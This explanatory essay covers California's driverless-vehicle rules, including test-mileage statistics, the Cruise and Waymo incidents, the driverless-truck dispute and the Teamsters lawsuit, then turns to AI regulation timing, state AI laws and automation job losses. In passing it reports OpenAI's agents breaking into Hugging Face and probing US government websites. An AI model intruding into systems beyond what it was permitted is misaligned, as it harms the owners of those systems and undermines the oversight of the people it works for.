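California is the only state that requires a specific number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. The required distances are long enough to reveal common faults but far too short to show how often a vehicle will kill someone.

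In 2013 about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. Suppose a driverless fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile and drives n miles. The chance that nobody dies is approximately:

e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no more deadly than human drivers, it has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives:

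n = 3.0 ÷ r

With r at 1.09 per 100 million, n is about 275 million miles. The table shows what shorter distances would prove.

| Miles driven without a death | Highest death rate the result leaves open, compared with human drivers | Chance that a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (both stages, light vehicles) | 2,750 times | 99% |
| 1 million (both stages, heavy vehicles) | 275 times | 90% |
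| 200 million | 1.4 times | almost zero |
| 275 million | the same | almost zero |

A truck maker that completes the full million miles without a fatal crash has shown only that its trucks are less than 275 times as deadly as ordinary traffic. Showing that they are no deadlier than ordinary traffic would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one death, even if the trucks were safer than human drivers.

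*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study whose abstract the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, made this kind of calculation. It concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe by driving them before release, because the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough. The study recommended finding other ways to demonstrate safety and writing regulations that could change with the technology.

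Waymo has since come close to distances that looked impossible in 2016. Its cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to Webnews' *Robotaxi vietati autostrada California* (2026). But Waymo could hardly have driven so far without paying customers, so regulators can get this kind of statistical proof only after they let the cars onto the road. The miles also come from a series of software versions, in cities that Waymo chose. The national death rate includes country roads, storms and drunk drivers, so even 275 million safe miles in Phoenix and San Francisco would not show how the same cars would perform in rural Montana.

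Required mileage is much better at finding frequent faults than rare ones. If a car makes a mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, it has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 50,000 miles. If it makes the mistake once every million miles, the chance is only 5%. A company can't wait for rare dangers, so it has to create them, for example by simulating a child running out from behind a parked van thousands of times. The company presents this evidence in its safety case. The main weakness of a safety case is that people can only test for dangers they have thought of, and some of the problems in California came as a surprise.

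### Problems on the road and the rules that followed

In August 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, and the company agreed. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had at first omitted the dragging from its account of the crash.

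Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives, so it no longer has to choose between requesting voluntary changes and suspending a permit. Companies must also report more about collisions, as well as system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. The DMV had been holding public sessions on the new rules since 2023, so Cruise's failures probably influenced the rules but did not start the process.

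Emergency crews also complained that driverless cars got in their way. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 about cars that drove into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. California's new requirements had taken effect a week earlier. A company must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Local officials can also send it an electronic message that closes an area, and the company then has two minutes to order its vehicles to leave or stay away.

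Police needed a new procedure for traffic violations by driverless cars because there is no driver to ticket. Since July 1, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car was dangerous. The notices give the DMV a record of how each company's vehicles behave in ordinary traffic, which crash reports would not provide.

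Some failures affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stalled in the road. Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires companies to have enough communications capacity to help many vehicles at the same time. If a whole fleet fails, the company must tell local governments where its vehicles are and send technicians to move the ones it can't recover remotely. A company can face a penalty of up to $10,000 if its vehicle blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes.

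Most of this law takes effect in July 2028, about two and a half years after the power cut. That may be soon enough for robotaxis, which change slowly and stall in public view. If robotaxis had improved as quickly as the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models did in the autumn of 2026, the law would apply to vehicles very different from the ones that prompted it.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

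In November 2026, the DMV used its power to restrict where vehicles drive, after Waymo had failed more than once to fix the same problem. Waymo had begun offering driverless rides on California freeways a year earlier. In April and May 2026, its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in California and Arizona. The company stopped its freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June to correct the fault, and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

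Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 Waymos have driven into closed freeway lanes since October 1. On November 6, the company changed where its cars could operate to keep them away from closures, but three days later, three of them drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones. Another Waymo had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

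On November 11 the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state. It told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then also stopped its freeway rides in other states, and later that month it recalled about 4,500 robotaxis.

To get the order lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets. It plans to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, which in effect returns it to the first stage of the permit process there.

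This is a good example of what staged deployment can do, because the failures were visible, nobody was hurt, and the DMV could restrict the dangerous part of the service without closing the rest. It also shows why a regulator needs this power, since Waymo twice mistakenly thought it had fixed the problem. But road workers were at risk while Waymo learned, and they had not agreed to take part in a test. Their associations and the transport unions have warned that crews often avoid accidents by making eye contact with a driver.

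The DMV was also right to act on particular incidents instead of waiting for crash statistics, because an average crash rate would not have shown that the cars were driving towards people repairing the road. Californian authorities had recorded 572 crashes involving driverless vehicles in 2026 by November 19, of which 536 involved Waymos, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). These totals mostly reflect the size of Waymo's fleet and don't show who caused the crashes. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, while its analysis of federal data showed Waymo's crash rate per mile falling. For example, if a fleet drives four times as far and has three times as many crashes, its crash rate falls by a quarter.

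### A human in every truck

The DMV's permits depend on whether a vehicle is safe, so they don't protect drivers from losing their jobs. To provide that protection, California's unions backed bills that would have required a trained human operator on board every heavy driverless vehicle. Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In the first veto, he called the bill unnecessary because the DMV already had enough authority to regulate the trucks. He also asked the state's labour agency to develop recommendations on the effect on jobs.

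Permanently requiring a human operator would have preserved jobs but removed much of the reason to build driverless trucks. FreightWaves quotes Earl Adams, a policy executive at the driverless truck company PlusAI, pointing out that human drivers have to stop and rest. If a truck had to carry a person, its owner would still pay a wage and would presumably still have to limit that person's hours. The unions and the companies therefore had little room to compromise on the operator requirement, though both could accept a faster emergency phone line.

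The DMV lifted its ban on heavy vehicles in April 2026, and testing began within months. *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation* (Herger, 2026) reports that Kodiak, a driverless truck company based in California, received the first permit in August. Its trucks must start with safety drivers, so the rules create a few driving jobs at first, but they don't delay job losses for long. A company with ten test trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year can complete both testing stages in a year, not counting the DMV's review of its applications.

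### The missing economic assessment

The Teamsters sued the DMV on August 5, 2026. In a statement that day, Teamsters California (2026) argued that the department had avoided a legally required study and had kept the public from learning how driverless trucks would affect the economy, jobs and safety.

California agencies must prepare a detailed economic assessment of any new rule whose expected costs or benefits to the state exceed $50 million in a year. The DMV estimated that its rules would cost people and businesses $5.8 million, so it didn't prepare one. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the Teamsters put the direct costs at almost $288 million in the first year, or almost $576 million with indirect costs.

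The estimates differ so much mainly because the union counts what companies would invest to enter the California market, including buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. The union says the DMV left this out. The court may therefore have to decide whether an agency must count spending that its rule allows but doesn't require. If so, even a fifth of the union's direct estimate would exceed the threshold.

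The $288 million doesn't measure the harm to drivers, because some of it would pay the wages of people who test and repair the trucks. The union's best legal argument therefore relies partly on jobs that the rules would create. The union wants the court to cancel the rules until the DMV has completed the assessment and consulted the public. Winning would not directly protect existing jobs, because the DMV could then publish a study that predicted heavy job losses and adopt the same rules again. But it would give drivers time and better information, which they could use to press for a stronger law.

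William Riggs, who directs a research initiative on driverless vehicles at the University of San Francisco, rejects the claim that the DMV rushed. He told the Los Angeles Times that the department had spent more than a year on proposals, public hearings and revisions (*California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*). This is a fair reply on the safety rules, which the DMV revised several times, but a long process can still omit a study that the law requires. No ruling in the Teamsters' lawsuit had been reported by late November 2026.

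### How many jobs

Estimates of how many jobs are at stake differ. The union's complaint refers to more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers. Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, reports that the union warned of around 400,000 lost jobs, while the Los Angeles Times counts more than 130,000 freight truck drivers in the state. The totals may include different kinds of driver. The union says the DMV claimed its rules would not eliminate a single job.

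The large figures are counts of people whose jobs driverless trucks might eventually do, not forecasts of how many will lose them or when. The DMV's estimate of zero could be right for the first year, when every test truck in the state may still have a driver, but badly wrong for the next twenty. Even a good assessment of the first year might therefore miss most of the effect.

The companies' plans give some idea of the pace. Aurora, which already runs driverless trucks in other states, intends to add 200 by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030. Companies often miss such targets, but if Aurora meets them and each truck does the work of two drivers because it doesn't need to sleep, its trucks would replace about 60,000 drivers nationwide in four years. This would be a serious loss for those drivers but far from the end of the occupation.

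Riggs expects automation to create jobs in fleet operations, maintenance and logistics. Some drivers could move into these jobs, but the new work may be in a different town, pay less or need skills that a 55-year-old driver doesn't have. The DMV's permit rules do not require companies that replace drivers to retrain or hire them.

### The next governor and Congress

The drivers may do better in politics than in court. The Teamsters say that Xavier Becerra, who won the election for governor in November, promised during the campaign to reverse the rules on heavy vehicles. Bonk reports that Becerra wrote in March that trucks still needed drivers. He made few specific promises, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Xavier Becerra is California’s next governor* (2026), so this one is unusually definite, if the union's account is accurate. The union also cites a poll in which four in five California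 voters wanted a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle.

Becerra takes office in January 2027. If he asks the DMV to change the rules by the usual procedure, the change could take a year or more, since the last revision took a year from formal proposal to adoption. Truck companies could complete much of their required testing in that time. He could also sign the kind of bill Newsom vetoed, if the legislature passed one again.

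The SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would stop states from restricting the introduction of driverless vehicles if the manufacturer has prepared a safety case. California required safety cases so it could examine companies more closely, but under this law a safety case might prevent the state from requiring a driver for any reason, including to protect jobs. Sidley considers the bill's prospects uncertain.

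California's safety rules grew out of testing because each failure gave the DMV or the legislature a specific problem that it already had the authority to correct. Job losses are different because a truck that replaces its driver is working as its maker intended, so testers won't record this as a fault. Unless lawmakers separately decide that drivers should keep their jobs or receive something in return for losing them, more testing will only make the trucks safer.

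The unions have had more success where their demands also improved safety. Labour organisations supported Senate Bill 1246, which requires companies to use remote drivers who work in the United States and to send local technicians to stranded vehicles. The bill will therefore create some jobs in California, although its main provisions don't reserve any of them for truck drivers who lose their jobs to driverless vehicles.

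## How product testing can lead to regulation

California's rules for driverless cars depended on four conditions: people used the cars, evidence of the failures reached the DMV, the DMV had the power to act, and its rules took effect while the cars still had much the same faults. Any of these conditions can fail for AI systems that write, program and answer questions.

Testing a computer program has led to regulation before. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, describes how American Airlines extended its flight-booking program to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or cost more. Congress investigated, and the airline's president argued that this advantage was the whole point of building the system. New regulations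 eventually addressed the practice.

People often can't tell that an AI system has harmed them. A defendant whom a program rates as likely to reoffend can't compare that score with other people's. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared thousands of scores from a program called COMPAS and reported that it gave Black people higher risk scores than similar white people. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces, and the company confirmed it. In both cases, the evidence emerged because someone outside the company happened to look.

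Compulsory reporting is more dependable. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most advanced models, lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California (2025). It also protects whistleblowers. But the office may not be able to do much about a report. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks the law, but it gives nobody the power to withdraw a model from use, whereas the DMV can withdraw a car.

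### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing is the hardest part of getting from product testing to regulation. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harm is apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

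Staged testing is meant to reveal a product's harms while the product is still easy to regulate. A trial with a thousand users can reveal some harms long before a hundred million people have the product. Few customers depend on the product at that stage, and its maker has less reason to fight a rule against it if the trial goes badly.

Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply. He preferred several competing options to one, many small units to a few large ones, and low fixed costs. Long lead times and specialised infrastructure make mistakes expensive. His approach suits a model that an AI company can change on its own servers within a day, but it does not suit the data centres that run the model. Switching the model off also doesn't bring back typists whom a hospital has dismissed.

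*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares Collingridge's dilemma with about forty years of experience and concludes that control often did catch up with technology. Regulators coped well with new machines that did harm in familiar ways, such as emitting a known pollutant. They also coped with civil aviation and with nuclear power, which Collingridge had considered the worst case, because a limited number of expert organisations ran these systems and could build in several layers of protection. They did worse when the kind of harm was new, when it depended on how people behaved, or when the technology was hard to define. The article puts AI among the hard-to-define technologies, for which a single rule can easily cover too much or too little.

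AI seems to belong in two of these groups. A handful of companies build the most powerful models, so a government can supervise them somewhat as it supervises airlines, but the uses of those models are as varied as office work. This difference helps explain why recent American laws concentrate on large developers. According to the article, late control counts as a success only if the damage done in the meantime isn't sudden or irreversible.

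### A model of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful, if the society can learn about the harm over time. Every sector of the model economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. A sector that has already switched may then be unable to switch back.

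Let µ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it is. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident, so µ falls:

fall in µ per year = λ × µ × (1 − µ)

In the paper's example, µ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster µ is about 8%, and after 40 years it is about 3%. A sector should switch once

extra output now > µ × λ × η × lasting loss if stuck

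where η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The right-hand side shrinks as µ falls, so sectors should switch one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do least damage. If they all switched at once and the disaster came, many would be stuck.

Surprisingly, faster growth in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does proportionately more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth increases the potential damage. Faster growth also means that more of the technology's total value lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little of it.

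In their example the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck after a disaster, the damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and people discount the future at 4% a year. Putting these numbers into the paper's formula gives the following dates:

| Best time to adopt | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
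|---|---|---|
| First sector | year 18 | year 9 |
| Half of all sectors | year 35 | year 48 |
| All sectors | year 43 | year 59 |

The faster-growing technology should start spreading earlier, because it soon offers much more output than the old technology. The slower-growing one overtakes it after about 22 years, when each has reached only about 7% of sectors. Faster growth therefore goes with slower adoption only after that point, though this is the larger part of the process.

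The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. The abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), limits the surprising result to cases where damages are both large and proportional to the technology's productivity. The model also gives enough weight to output in 2080 to make a wait of decades worthwhile. A sick person who might benefit from the technology now could reasonably object. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse. The example is therefore a poor guide to how long a government should wait, but the reason to go gradually doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

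Companies left to themselves would adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from disinformation that harms everyone else, so one of the most dangerous uses might come first. The model's remedy is a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms would not pay for. The best tax changes over time:

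yearly growth of the tax = yearly growth of the technology − λ × (1 − µ)

For the technology that grows 2.6% a year, the tax initially falls 1.4% a year, so regulation should loosen as long as nothing goes wrong. If λ were 2% instead of 5%, people would learn more slowly and the tax would initially rise 1% a year. Regulation should therefore tighten, even without an accident, when a technology improves faster than people learn about its dangers.

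A government may know too little to set a separate tax for every sector. It could instead let the less dangerous sectors decide for themselves whether to use the technology, while banning it in the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox and prove that some version of it is better than no regulation, provided that firms in every sector do not bear all of the damage they cause.

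### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology's harms at the same speed whether every sector uses it or none does. This assumption, made mostly for simplicity, removes the main reason for testing products in the world. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm becomes visible only through use, and that people are more likely to notice it as use increases.

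Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 4 in each. If people can't learn whether it is harmful, it is worth using only when the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose full use in the first period would reveal any harm, people could then stop, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. At a 35% chance of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.4. The second has an expected gain of 0.9 × 65%, or about 0.59, because people continue only if the technology is safe. The gain outweighs the loss, so the technology is worth using, and this holds up to a chance of harm of about 39%.

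If people can't stop, the answer at 35% is not to start. At 20%, somebody who expected to learn nothing would adopt the technology everywhere at once. Somebody who expected to learn from use would begin with a little over two thirds of possible uses and add the rest if no harm appeared. Gans compares the cases with one in which nobody can learn:

| How people discover harm | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
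|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| By testing it in a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

An optimist here is someone who thinks a technology's expected benefit is larger than its expected damage. A delay is justified when the technology would be hard to withdraw and someone is learning during the delay. If a harm can only be discovered through use, nobody can learn about it under a complete ban.

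Both conditions vary between kinds of AI. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model breaks into protected computers, and a company cannot take back the model's weights once it has published them, so there is a good case for delaying such a release. Researchers can learn much less in a laboratory about how a chatbot will affect schools. Gans points out that AI could discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but could also give them new ways to learn, and that it would take time to see which effect is larger. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as their example of a change that may be irreversible. A trial in a few schools would fit both arguments because it would produce evidence while leaving other schools unchanged.

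Gans's model probably understates how much a small trial can reveal. In the model, a trial covering 1% of possible use has only a 1% chance of exposing a harm, but common faults show up much sooner, as they do in driverless cars. Rare harms may well appear only with wide use. Gans also considers only one government. When there are many, each can wait for evidence from the others, so they may all run too few trials.

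### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies in stages set by calendar dates rather than test results. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and based it largely on which uses of AI seemed risky. Lawmakers wrote much of the part on general-purpose models after ChatGPT made those models famous, so it was shaped by experience from use. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due in August 2026.

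The EU then postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued for a delay mainly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. This is a sensible reason to postpone a duty, but it is not evidence that the systems are safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the EU loosened its rules without the good news that would justify doing so. Starting in December 2026, the same law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, in response to harm that people had already suffered.

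The Act also provides for supervised test environments, called regulatory sandboxes. A company can try out a system there for a limited time before selling it, under a plan agreed with a national authority. It can use records from the test to help show that it complies with the law. If it follows the plan in good faith, the authority won't fine it for mistakes, though it must still pay for damage to others. Sandboxes help with Collingridge's dilemma because officials see how a system works before millions of people depend on it. But participation is voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide are unlikely to take part.

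### The laws of New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, resembles California's Senate Bill 53. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws deal mainly with catastrophes that have not happened, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, so evidence from use cannot have been the main reason for them. But they make it more likely that authorities will receive such evidence in future.

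On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state with an AI safety law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. They must report dangerous incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody is in imminent danger. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to be covered (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

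Evidence from use had some influence in Illinois. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the state's House, said the harms were not theoretical. He cited two cases from use, a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and an attack on a water utility that involved AI. He also cited a case from private testing, Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had at first judged too dangerous to release. However, the law's text largely follows the California and New York laws, so these cases explain its urgency better than its content. Governor JB Pritzker signed it five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

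The audits leave a large gap because they check only whether a developer has obeyed the law and followed its own published safety framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards.

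The law also loosens regulation in one respect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law reserves AI regulation for the state. Chicago therefore can't try a stricter rule of its own. This saves companies from following dozens of local rules, but it removes a way to test rules on a small scale before applying them widely.

### California's auditing laws

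California had tried earlier to require audits. A draft of Senate Bill 53 required a yearly audit, but the final law did not, and the committee's analysis lists other AI bills that lost similar requirements. Industry groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed procedures or rules of conduct.

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that address this objection. According to CIO Dive, Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and Senate Bill 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems. The second law is voluntary. The idea behind it resembles a 2023 proposal, discussed by Gans, in which the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark suggested that governments set the goals and license private regulators to meet them.

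The incidents of 2026 can have contributed little to Senate Bill 813. Its sponsor introduced it in February 2025, and the state Senate passed it in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* credits the central idea to an expert panel that advised the governor, though McNerney also mentioned that week's warnings about AI. According to Gizmodo, Newsom told Politico that recent incidents "reinforce" what California had long recognised. The incidents may have made it easier to sign a bill whose drafters had already anticipated the problem.

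### The White House accord

Recent events seem to have mattered most for the weakest of these measures, a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. In mid-September 2026 President Trump was still rejecting AI guardrails. On September 29, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, he signed the accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The timing suggests that the incidents helped change his position, though pressure from the companies may also have contributed.

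### Legislative and model cycles

Models held the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index for a median of about seven weeks. The table compares this with how long the new rules took or will take.

| Rule | Period measured | Weeks | Equivalent in median leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Proposal (April 2021) to first new date (December 2027) | 345 | 49 |
| California's Senate Bill 813 | Introduction (February 2025) to start (January 2027) | 97 | 14 |
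| Illinois audits | Signature (July 2026) to start (January 2028) | 78 | 11 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signature (December 2025) to start (January 2027) | 54 | 8 |
| White House accord | Hugging Face's announcement (July 2026) to signature (September 2026) | 11 | 1.5 |

The periods begin at different points, so readers can't use the table to rank the legislatures. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the last, and an auditor can inspect a company's records whichever model it sells. Still, if the index keeps rising at Epoch's recent rate, it will gain about 21 points between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of its audits, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

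Rules about particular model abilities or kinds of company will become outdated fastest. If powerful models become cheap enough for a company with $100 million in revenue to train one, the Illinois audit requirement won't apply to that company. Requirements to report incidents, keep records and protect whistleblowers should last longer, because they depend less on what the models can do.

Legislatures can also save time by giving an agency standing authority in advance. The California DMV didn't need a new law to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, so it was able to act two days after the last failures. Existing and proposed AI laws contain slower versions of this. Under Senate Bill 53, California's Department of Technology recommends updates once a year, an interval about seven times the median lead, and the legislature must still pass them. Under the Great American AI Act, a federal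 bill its sponsors published as a discussion draft in June 2026, licensed auditors would check large developers twice a year.

In 2024 Anthropic wrote that nobody yet knew which standards a testing regime should use and proposed building a prototype to find out. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which a regulator could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Such rules would supply the power that the state laws lack, but they would also require a regulator that understands the models, which may be harder to create than the legal power. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to a seven-member standards commission in a draft of Senate Bill 813, arguing that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses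 AI.

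## How worker protection could grow as automation spreads

The speed of automation matters to workers even if the same jobs disappear in the end. Although a late safety rule can still make the next AI model safer, retraining does little for somebody who has already given up looking for work.

Suppose 100,000 people in a region lose their jobs to automation, and local colleges can retrain 15,000 people a year. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, 10,000 people need retraining each year, and the colleges have room for all of them. If the losses happen over two years, the colleges can retrain only 30,000 people in that time, leaving 70,000 still waiting.

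The colleges could clear this queue in under five more years if everybody stayed in it, but some people would stop waiting. The table assumes that nobody gives up in the first two years, and that a fifth of the people still waiting give up at the end of each year after that.

| Year | Lose their jobs | Retrain | Give up | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
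| 3 | 0 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 44,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 15,000 | 5,800 | 23,200 |
| 5 | 0 | 15,000 | 1,640 | 6,560 |
| 6 | 0 | 6,560 | 0 | 0 |

About 18,400 people never return to work. In the ten-year case, nobody has to wait, and the colleges have 5,000 spare places every year.

### A model of the retraining queue

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models this problem for a whole economy. He takes the share of jobs that automation eventually replaces as fixed and varies only how quickly firms get there. Automation follows an S-shaped curve, and people lose jobs fastest when it is half finished:

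peak yearly job losses, as a share of all workers = ī × κ ÷ 4

Here ī is the share of jobs eventually lost, and κ is the speed of adoption. If ī is 30% and κ is 0.4, the middle 80% of the losses happen over about 11 years, and at the peak 3% of all workers lose their jobs each year. Doubling κ cuts the time to five and a half years and raises the peak to 6%.

Displaced workers then either retrain, at a yearly rate ρ, or leave the labour force for good, at a yearly rate µ. If both rates stayed constant, the share who left for good would be:

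µ ÷ (ρ + µ)

If displaced workers return to work at a rate (ρ) of 30% and leave the workforce permanently at a rate (µ) of 3%, about 9% of them never work again. If µ rises to 10%, that share rises to a quarter.

Fast automation raises µ in two ways. People see a crowded training system and expect a long wait, and wages fall in the remaining jobs as retrained workers compete for them:

wage ÷ starting wage = (starting workers ÷ current workers)^(1/σ)

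The exponent depends on σ, which measures how readily employers take on more people when pay falls. Suppose automation replaces 30% of jobs, half of the people who held them move into the other 70%, and σ is 2. The remaining jobs then have 85 workers for every 70 they had before, and pay in them falls by about 9%, which gives displaced workers less reason to retrain for them.

In this model, firms automate faster than is best for society because a firm that replaces its workers doesn't bear the effects of the longer queue it creates. Better retraining gets more people through the queue, which raises the speed of automation that is best for society, so Levy Yeyati does not conclude that governments should simply slow automation down.

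Wage statistics also need careful interpretation. In the model, people who still have jobs after fast automation can earn more than they would have after slow automation, because so many of their competitors have left the labour force.

The model's training system grows in proportion to the queue, unlike the colleges in the example, so a long queue hurts people only by discouraging them. This probably understates the damage where the number of training places is fixed. But the basic model also leaves out new kinds of work and the higher output that could raise demand for the remaining workers. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that leaving out higher output makes the case for intervention look stronger than it is. The model also has no retirement, which can absorb slow job losses without retraining.

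Nobody has yet tested the model on job losses caused by AI. Its best support comes from research, cited by Levy Yeyati, on American areas that faced competition from Chinese imports. Employment and wages there stayed low for more than a decade, and many people left the labour force permanently.

### What payroll records show

Job losses from AI are hard to find in total employment so far, but young workers may already be affected. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

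Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

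Employers mostly reduced these jobs by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, although the gap remains when they add those firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for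 Young Workers*, that estimates accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

One rival explanation is remote work. Many jobs that AI can help with are also jobs people can do from home, and managers may avoid hiring beginners they can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this using Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work by occupation, and the gap remained. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the decline is concentrated where AI does the task itself.

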